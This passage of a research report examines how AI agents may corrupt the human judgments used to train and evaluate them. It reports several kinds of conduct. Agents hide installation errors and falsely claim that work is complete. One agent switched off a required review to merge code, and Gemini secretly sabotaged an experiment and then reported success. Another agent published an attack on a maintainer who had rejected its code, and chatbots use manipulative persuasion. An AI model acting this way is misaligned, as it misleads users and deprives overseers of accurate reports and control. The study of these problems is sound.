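One of their examples is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. The rater sees only the log. If the installation fails, the log normally shows an error message, but the agent can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. The log is then empty, as it would be if the agent had never tried to install the program.

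Suppose the outcomes have the invented values in this table. A hidden failure is worse than a reported one because the user finds out later and has no message to explain it.

| What happens | What the rater sees | True value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| It fails and the log reports it | Error message | −2 | −2 |
| It fails and the agent hides it | Nothing | −5 | −1 |
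| The agent never tries | Nothing | 0 | −1 |

A rater who sees an empty log reasonably thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent never tried. Their estimate is therefore 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. An error message scores −2, so hiding a failure earns the agent a better label than reporting it.

If half of all attempts fail, an agent that reports its failures is worth 4 points per attempt on average, and the rater's labels also average 4. An agent that hides its failures is worth 2.5, but its labels average 4.5, so training on these labels favours hiding. Training favours reporting instead if the rater's suspicion of an empty log rises above 40%, because an empty log then looks worse to the rater than an error message.

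Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The trained agent gets higher ratings than the best possible agent, and the rater overestimates its work by more. In the example, the average overestimate is 2 points for the trained agent and 0 for the best possible agent.

Making raters more suspicious can cause a different fault, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. Some programs install silently when all goes well. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. The log keeps the rater from underestimating the work but makes the work worse. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

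They prove that, in a broad class of cases, at least one of these two faults must appear. If the trained agent is best according to the labels but not in fact, and the agent that is best in fact is not best according to the labels, then the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also assumes that raters choose in a consistent, mildly random way based on what they believe, though real raters are probably less orderly.

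There would be no such gap between labels and value if the rater were perfectly rational and knew exactly how the agent behaved. In the example, they would know that this agent always tries, so an empty log means a hidden failure. Nobody has such a rater, but the result is a reason to tell raters what the current version of a model tends to do.

### Working backwards from what raters believe

Lang and colleagues also considered correcting for the raters' blind spots during training. If developers knew what a rater would believe after seeing each log, the training program could treat the label as a rating of what the rater believed the agent did, rather than of what it actually did. The researchers tested this on four tiny versions of the installation examples, with a simulated rater. Ordinary training found the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account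 found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

The idea fails in the remaining case because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard error messages. A program can learn from the labels how much the rater values successful installations in general, but not whether the rater values the two kinds equally. It could therefore assign a very high value to installing with errors suppressed and still fit every label, and more labels of the same kind would not rule this out.

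In practice, nobody can list what a rater believes about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces those sequences with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". In their theory, each feature's value to the rater is multiplied by how strongly the rater believes it is present, and the rating is the sum of these products. For example, OpenAI's robot hand only appeared to grasp an object. If developers know that the rater believed in the grasp, they can treat the approval as evidence that the rater values grasping, and reward real grasps in later training.

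This works only if the raters' beliefs vary enough. Suppose raters care about whether a program is correct and whether it is tidy, but always believe that tidy programs are correct and untidy ones are wrong. Their ratings then show how much they value the two features together, but not how much they value each one. If raters sometimes recognise that an untidy program is correct, the two values can be separated.

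Developers would still need to know what raters believe and have a system that can tell a real grasp from a fake one. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models for this, because these models may already represent many of the concepts people use. They show mathematically that the developers' list of features need not match the raters' own, as long as it can express whatever the raters might value. The work is entirely theoretical, so it is unclear whether anyone can model a rater accurately enough to be useful.

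### When the better answer carries a bias

Even a rater who sees everything and judges well can reward a trait unintentionally. The model in training usually writes the answers that raters compare, and a label records which answer is better but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed how a bias can spread this way.

They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer requests containing the words "can you" in one of two ways. About half the time it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI", and otherwise it gave a poorer answer that didn't. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 requests and had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They paired the best and worst answers to each request for training.

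In 41.21% of the pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the losing answer did. Human raters who followed the same procedure produced a similar split of 36.05% to 1.31%. But when the researchers gave the judge, GPT-4.1, pairs of answers with similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, yet the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

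Training on these labels with two standard methods raised the share of all answers that mentioned AI from about 19% to nearly 100%. A lighter kind of optimisation, in which the model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, raised it from 20% to 60%. The lighter method also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation.

The effect did not depend on the trigger words, but it did require the link between bias and quality. When biased answers were only slightly better than the rest, their share still tripled, from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were about equally good, it did not rise at all. Two small models without the habit also picked up some of the bias when trained on the tampered labels, one going from 10.0% to 21.4% and the other from 11.0% to 15.0%. Mixing 5% of such pairs into an ordinary dataset was enough to produce a biased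 reward model.

The researchers tested several defences:

- Three reward models designed to resist this kind of error all let the bias grow. One reached a bias rate of 100%. The other two stopped at 59% and 67%, but their answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the first.
- Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model helped by the fifth round. By then nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer set winners apart from losers. Quality also improved more slowly.
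- A detector looked for answers that fell into two separate groups with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 requests for the tampered model and two for an ordinary one, but its false positive rate for picking out requests with the trigger was 56%.

The researchers partly created the trade-off between bias and quality by teaching the model to write its good answers with the bias. An ordinary model could presumably write good answers without it. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether a link between bias and quality arises naturally in standard training.

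Despite its name, alignment tampering is not a clear case of tampering through people. The first two conditions hold in a sense, because people's labels shape the score and the reward model ends up rewarding a useless word. But nobody misled the raters. They chose the better answer each time, and a second rater with unlimited time would have agreed. The error came later, when the reward model was trained on those choices and misidentified what the raters had liked.

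The third condition is only partly met. The word "AI" persists because it earns reward, but training removes the habit of writing worse answers without it, because those answers lose. A model that deliberately held back its best work to protect some trait would be giving up score, which is the opposite of what the condition describes. Hahm and colleagues make a similar distinction between reward tampering, which aims at more reward, and alignment tampering, which reinforces an unwanted behaviour and does not require awareness of training.

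In one of their tests, the bias grew even though the reward was sound. They used four outside reward models, none of which favoured the word "AI" in matched pairs, to pick the best of several answers. The bias still grew because the better answers were the biased ones. Better raters would not fix this. Developers would have to break the link between quality and bias, for example by having raters compare biased and unbiased answers of equal quality.

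### Did raters teach models to flatter?

Sycophancy is the most familiar fault blamed on raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a theory of when they could be responsible. In an idealised form of training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If agreeing with a user's false claim gets more reward than correcting it, agreement becomes more common.

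How much more often the model agrees with false claims depends heavily on how often it did so at the start. Suppose agreeing earns one point more than correcting, and β = 2. A model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 65% of the time, while one that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.7%. Raters' bias can therefore turn a moderate tendency to agree into a strong one, but it has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false claims.

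This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that small open models picked up most of their sycophancy from raw text and example answers, before any preference training. In several comparisons, preference training reduced it. One of the largest late increases, of 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in one model's final training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, so raters' preference for agreement can't directly explain it.

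The researchers also looked for the source in the training data. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and measured how strongly different examples produced it. Preference data scored about the same on average as the example answers that models imitate in fine-tuning, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from fine-tuning, and many of the top ones involved personas. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive. Counting examples may also understate the effect of preference data, which teaches a model the difference between two answers rather than giving it one to copy.

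These results undermine the common inference that a sycophantic model became so because of its raters. In all three model families, the answers that won comparisons scored higher for sycophancy than the answers that lost, so the labels did favor it, but they added little to the sycophancy already there. The tests don't cover other ways of misleading a rater, such as inventing evidence or hiding a failed installation. A company that gives approval more weight than these open recipes do could also get a different result, as OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests.

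Raters may still have influenced the fine-tuning data indirectly, because larger commercial models wrote much of it, and those models had their own preference training. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate set of human preferences for sycophancy, and it scored lower than either kind of training data. This is mild evidence that raters were not the original source of the sycophancy, but the companies have not published the training details needed to settle the question.

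## How far can AI systems change what people decide and report?

An incentive to influence evaluators does harm only if the agent can influence them. Since 2025, researchers have measured AI's influence on people in several large randomised experiments. The participants were mostly voters, shoppers and app users, not people checking an agent's work, so the results are only indirect evidence of how far an agent could corrupt its own scores.

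### Training a chatbot to change opinions

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested political persuasion on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation.

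The researchers also optimised some chatbots for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. Training from human feedback uses reward models in a similar way, but there the score reflects people's ratings of an answer instead of their opinions about a policy.

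With open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It raised a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the reward model's selection to make much difference.

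Accuracy probably fell because the persuasive replies contained more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told a later version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive, since a model told to make facts up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So this kind of training can make a model less truthful even if false claims don't raise its score, as long as making many claims does and nobody checks them.

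People can't be relied on to notice when a persuader makes false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

That study compared AI systems with human persuaders. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, it still had a 4.1-point advantage. It lost this advantage only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per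 conversation instead of 37.

An agent explaining its work to a reviewer could have the same advantage, because it can give reasons faster than the reviewer can check them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who audit AI systems as possible targets of persuasion, but didn't test persuasion on them.

### Signatures, donations and purchases

Agreeing with a statement in a survey has no consequences for the person who does it. Signing or buying something is closer to what an evaluator does, because it leaves a record that someone else will rely on.

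In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes. In the second of their two experiments, persuasion raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points compared with a group that chatted about a neutral topic.

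A chatbot's effect on people's opinions was a poor guide to its effect on whether they signed a petition. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But giving facts about the issue, one of the best strategies for changing opinions, was the worst for winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The chatbots' effect on opinions was mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while their effect on signing was mostly among people who already did. An agent might similarly get a reviewer who is already fairly satisfied with its work to approve it, without changing the reviewer's opinion.

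In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to treat as sponsored, so these should have been no better or worse on average than the rest. The last column shows how well participants could identify the promoted books afterwards, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

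| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

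A satisfaction survey would not have exposed the promotion. Participants were more satisfied with every version of the chatbot than with the search engine, but no more confident that their book suited them. Satisfaction was higher even with the version that listed sponsored books first without trying to persuade anyone, so it didn't depend on persuasion. When participants could take $1 in place of the book, about a third of each group kept the book. After participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion.

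*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found a similar effect on ratings. Its 233 participants considered imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants talked to a neutral agent, and others to an agent that secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were about 61% and 28% in the paper's results section, but 62% and 36% in its abstract.

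Between 76% and 87% of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still called it helpful. But in the financial scenarios, 97.5% of those who talked to the neutral agent called it helpful, so ratings would have reflected some of the difference between the agents. Participants' choices had no real consequences, and Sabour and colleagues did not follow up with them later.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the experiment measured how much a conversation with the model added to the effect of biased facts. The conversation added most in investment decisions, less in public policy, and least in health, where the model did worse than the cards in one comparison.

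The researchers instructed some versions of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of these versions' replies contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal. With or without these instructions, the model usually changed people's beliefs and actions by similar amounts, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases in a transcript would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much an agent had influenced its reviewer. The stakes were partly artificial because the researchers had invented the investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups, although participants believed they were giving up part of a real bonus.

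### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and many earn money from subscriptions and advertising. For these companies, time spent in a conversation is a measure of success, so a chatbot that persuades a user to stay directly changes the evaluation signal. That makes this case the closest match to tampering through people among the persuasion experiments.

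In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first examined six popular apps. They had a language model play the user 200 times per app, each time chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, neediness, curiosity or a similar appeal to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for well-being, and none of its replies did this.

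The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study, sent a goodbye message, and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to "goodbye" | Further messages from the user | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
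| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Demands an answer first | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained the extra messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each type of manipulative reply. Enjoyment did not explain them. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by at least 15 points out of 100 but did not change how much people expected to enjoy continuing. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it didn't need a long relationship.

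The researchers also read 250 conversations in which users wrote back after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. One user wrote "You can't stop me", which an app that counts messages would record as engagement.

Some of these tactics could drive users away later. In another experiment, people who read an exchange with the pleading or arm-grabbing reply said they would be more likely to stop using the app. The "one more thing" reply, which had raised engagement the most, had no such effect.

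By the report's three-part test, the first condition holds because users' messages raise the signal. The second holds if the target is a conversation that people want to continue. The third is unresolved, because the researchers scripted the replies in their experiment and can't tell how the real apps came to use theirs. A designer may have written clinginess into a character, or a model may have learned it from romantic fiction. Of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai used them least often, though its makers have described training chatbots for engagement. That is weak evidence against engagement training as the cause. The experiment was also artificial, because the researchers told participants to say goodbye. Even the most effective reply kept them only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one.

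### How long the influence lasts and who notices

Personal information about the listener adds little to political persuasion. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual, and these added 0.43 points on average. By contrast, the chatbot that learned to single out the 2% of users who could be manipulated gained a lot by telling them apart, because those users rewarded the opposite of what everyone else rewarded. In political persuasion, the same arguments may work on most people, so knowing personal details would help little.

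Most of the influence also fades. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. In the contest with debaters, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by a follow-up survey five to ten months later. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

How much protection this offers depends on when the evaluation happens. A recommender that changes people's tastes to get more clicks next month succeeds only if the change lasts until then. But a chatbot's flattery only has to work for the few seconds it takes someone to give a thumbs-up, and the rating stays in the training data after the effect fades.

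People's reactions to the AI itself also change over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more relationship-seeking, and others colder. On 100-point scales, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful.

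People rated the warm versions 11 points higher on how engaging they were after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Moderate warmth did better than extreme warmth, and giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations didn't affect these ratings. A company that trained on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot after repeated conversations. Warmth isn't necessarily manipulation, and people may reasonably enjoy it. But if the company's target is helpfulness, warmth would raise a score based on how engaging the chatbot feels without making it more helpful.

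Some people notice that an AI system is steering them. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 29% of those who talked to an agent given a list of psychological tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. With the agent that lacked the list, 13% did so, although that agent was just as effective at moving people to harmful options. Recognisable tactics may therefore alert people without adding much influence.

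In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, to study what makes manipulation noticeable. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusions on privacy and overconfidence, but often took flattery and politeness for ordinary help. A few recognised manipulative answers but still accepted or preferred them because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study is too small to estimate how common this is, but the shopping experiment also suggests that people can notice manipulation without resisting it, since more than half of its participants still chose a sponsored book despite warnings and labels.

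### From persuading people to corrupting a score

In none of these experiments did people judge work of known quality while an agent tried to influence the verdict. The effects might be smaller in that setting, because a trained inspector has a standard to apply and evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and may have to answer for mistakes. They might also be larger, because a reviewer often relies on the agent's own account of what it did, may have hundreds of other cases to get through, and can usually finish sooner by approving. The petition experiments suggest that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to the answer.

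Wen and colleagues found that raters approved more wrong answers from trained models. This comes close to measuring how far AI systems can change what people decide, but the training could have changed the answers and programs themselves as well as how convincing they were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.

Researchers could isolate it by keeping the work the same. Suppose they collected 200 finished programs, of which 100 pass a thorough set of hidden tests and 100 fail. Experienced programmers would approve or reject each program, and would earn more for correct decisions. For each program, the researchers would randomly assign a reviewer to one of three conditions:

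1. The reviewer sees only the program.
2. The reviewer also talks to an agent whose job is to help them judge the program correctly.
3. The reviewer also talks to an agent whose score depends on getting the program approved.

The second condition matters because a good explanation can help a reviewer. Without it, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having someone explain the code. The results might look like these invented ones:

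| What the reviewer gets | Good programs approved | Bad programs approved | Total approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 80 | 30 | 110 | 150 |
| Program and helpful agent | 88 | 20 | 108 | 168 |
| Program and persuasive agent | 92 | 45 | 137 | 147 |

The programs are the same in every row, but the persuasive agent gets 29 more approvals than the helpful agent, 25 of them for bad programs. This raises its score by more than a quarter. Yet reviewers make almost as many correct decisions with the persuasive agent as with no agent, because it also talks them out of rejecting some good programs. Reporting only reviewers' accuracy could therefore hide the inflated score.

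The same design would work for ratings and log entries. Reviewers could score the programs from 1 to 10, or warehouse staff could record spoilage from photographs of crates that several inspectors had already graded. Repeating the task over several weeks would show whether people learn to resist the agent or grow tired of arguing with it. The researchers should also test an agent trained on reviewers' approvals, since testing one that is only instructed to persuade can't show what an agent would learn from training. Limiting some agents to 50 words per message would test whether the limit that removed AI's advantage over debaters also protects reviewers.

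The experiment would have to be large, because small effects matter more in evaluating agents than in politics. A campaign might ignore a tactic that wins over one more person in a hundred, but a widely used agent collects so many verdicts that training could learn from even a gain that small, as it could with clicks on a large platform.

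## Have working AI agents pressured or misled the people who judge their work?

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. This is the most direct known case of a working agent putting pressure on someone who judged its work. False reports are far more common. In thousands of recorded cases, coding agents have told users that work was finished or tested when it wasn't. Nobody has shown that any of these agents acted this way because doing so had raised a score.

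### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that they had been receiving so much poor code written with AI that they began to require that a human understand each contribution.

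On 10 February, an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun (2026), proposed a small change meant to make matplotlib faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work online with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the proposal, which he regarded as routine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh.

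The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's own contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. It claimed he had rejected the code because he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

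The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the account that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's instructions were to find and fix bugs, propose the changes and blog often about the work. The operator says they usually replied to its messages in five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". They deny asking for the attack or reading it before it went online. They say that when the agent told them about the angry reaction, they answered only that it should act more professionally.

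The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God." Its instructions included "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and a rule against being an asshole. None of them called for attacking anyone, but they clearly encouraged confrontation. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added.

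Nobody can verify this account, and the operator had reasons to play down their role. Shambaugh found from public records that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That pattern suggests a program running without breaks, but a human could still have been sending it instructions. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%.

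The attack did not get the code accepted. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile. They had also set the task aside to help new programmers learn, so an agent that completed it would have defeated part of its purpose. The post had more success with onlookers. By Shambaugh's informal estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. This suggests that an agent can turn other people against a reviewer even when it can't change the reviewer's decision.

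By the three-part test, this was at most a failed attempt at tampering through people. Shambaugh didn't change his decision, so the first condition, that a person's act changed the evaluation signal, wasn't met. If he had given in, the second condition would have held, because the maintainers concluded that the change wasn't worth making. There is no evidence for the third, that the behaviour persisted because it raised a score. The operator says they switched between models from several companies, and nothing suggests that any of those companies trained a model on whether matplotlib accepted its code. The agent might have kept the tactic by recording it in its own files, and "Fight back" reads like such a note, but Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

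The agent may not even have been trying to reverse the decision. Shambaugh thinks it wanted to shame him into accepting the code, and the post did argue that maintainers should judge code on its merits. But people often write angry posts after a rejection without expecting to change anything, and a language model could be imitating them.

Agents could learn to apply this kind of pressure if a developer chose between them by how many of their contributions projects accept. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and maintainers accept 300. If pressure reverses 2% of the 700 rejections, the agent gains 14 acceptances, an increase of nearly 5%, without writing better code. A public attack would probably lose the agent more acceptances than it gained, because other maintainers would start refusing its work, but polite, persistent private messages might not.

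### False reports and skipped reviews

In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, looking for agents that oversold their work or evaded monitoring. Transluce defined overselling as giving messages that, read alone, would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better checked than the evidence available to the agent supported. It defined evading monitoring as weakening a check or review of the agent's work without the user's permission. It called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

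It found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. At those rates, a company running 50 sessions a day would have about one severe case of each kind daily. But the sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, and may not be typical. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about review. Many sessions involved no review that an agent could evade, so the evasion rate must be higher among the sessions that did involve such review.

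An agent that oversells its work misleads the user who believes its report. Much of the monitor evasion was closer to direct tampering than to influencing people. In one session, the project's settings required another person to approve the agent's code. The agent switched off that requirement, merged the code into the main version of the project, and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automatic checks had passed and that it was merging the code. In other sessions, agents invented records of a review or an approval, which could mislead anyone who later relied on them.

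A larger study found many more false reports, but counted them differently. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, or roughly 3,600, the agent had misreported the status of its own work, usually by announcing success too early. For example, an agent would say that a feature worked, and the developer would immediately reply that it still failed. The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions, since some sessions contained several episodes and others none.

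Tang and colleagues could also count a false report only if the developer objected. Their figures therefore miss the cases that matter most here, in which a developer believed a false report and approved the work. The two studies aren't fully independent either, since 5,785 of the sessions came from the same public collection that Transluce used.

False reports made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, even as developers objected to agents' behaviour less often overall. The growth may partly reflect the increasing use of command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over larger jobs. False reports made up 26.66% of episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in sessions inside a code editor. Within each type of session, the rise was not statistically significant.

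Across all the kinds of misbehaviour that Tang and colleagues counted, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of episodes. But in 91.49% of the episodes with a fix recorded in the log, the agent made the fix only after the developer objected. Limiting the damage therefore depended heavily on developers checking what agents told them.

Many of Transluce's cases could meet the first two conditions of the three-part test, if the false report won an approval that counted towards a score. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues counted, the developer caught the problem, so any approval probably didn't last. Neither study tested the third condition. Tang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that training may reward working code and messages that announce completion because honest reporting is harder to measure.

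### Error, habit or learned behaviour?

An agent can give a false report by mistake, for example by misreading a long log or assuming that a command it started has finished. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of about 48% of the false reports, often because the conversation didn't show enough of what was happening in the project.

The report may also come from imitating human writing. People tend to summarize their work once they have finished it, so most of the summaries a model learns from probably describe success. The model could write "all tests pass" because such summaries usually end that way.

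The third possibility is that the agent has learned to seek high scores. In Lang and colleagues' example, a software installer gets better ratings by hiding its error messages. Raters who see only an agent's summary could similarly reward false claims of success.

A transcript can sometimes rule out a mistake. In one of Transluce's cases, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. For each one, the agent wrote down a specific choice the user had supposedly made, then saved the full list as the user's decisions. It couldn't have misread the answers, because there were none. But it may have been filling in a standard planning document out of habit, or training may have rewarded it for producing complete documents.

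Three comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Does the agent also report failure when it has succeeded? | What if a failed test appears just before the report? | What if approval counts towards the score in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Sometimes | It usually reports the failure | Little difference |
| Habit | Rarely | It may still claim success | Little difference |
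| Learned score-seeking | Rarely | It may still claim success | More false claims of success |

The last comparison is the most informative. Researchers could take a model as it was before reinforcement learning and train two copies on the same coding tasks. One copy would earn reward when its code passed hidden tests, regardless of its report, and the other when a user read its report and approved the work. If false claims became more common only in the second copy, rewarding approval would be the likely cause. Existing habits couldn't explain the difference by themselves, because both copies would start with the same ones.

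An easier test would be to tell an already trained agent that someone will check its report, and see whether it becomes more honest. An improvement would suggest that the agent takes its audience into account. If nothing changed, we could conclude little, because an agent can keep using a tactic that training rewarded without considering whether it will work this time.

Even a deliberate false report may have nothing to do with a score. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in simulated workplaces. To tell intent from error, they looked at what a model seemed to know, what else it could have done, what it wrote while reasoning, and how it behaved in similar runs. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment in the research project it was working on. It secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would have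 no effect, then reported that the run had completed successfully. It admitted this only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved data.

Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. In the run described here, it had written that cancelling the job openly would only lead the team to restart it, so it clearly acted on purpose. It misled the person who had to decide whether to release the result, but it seems to have done so to stop an experiment it objected to, not to get a better rating. Evidence that an agent lied on purpose is therefore not enough to meet the third condition.

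### Acting through a hesitant employee

Lynch and colleagues' simulation of a whistleblowing case shows how an agent can use a person to get around its own restrictions, though it is further from evaluation tampering. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant to a safety team at a fictional version of Anthropic. It found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and raised the problem with the people responsible and then with the company's leaders. They told it they had reviewed its concern and were confident in the result. At first, it accepted their decision.

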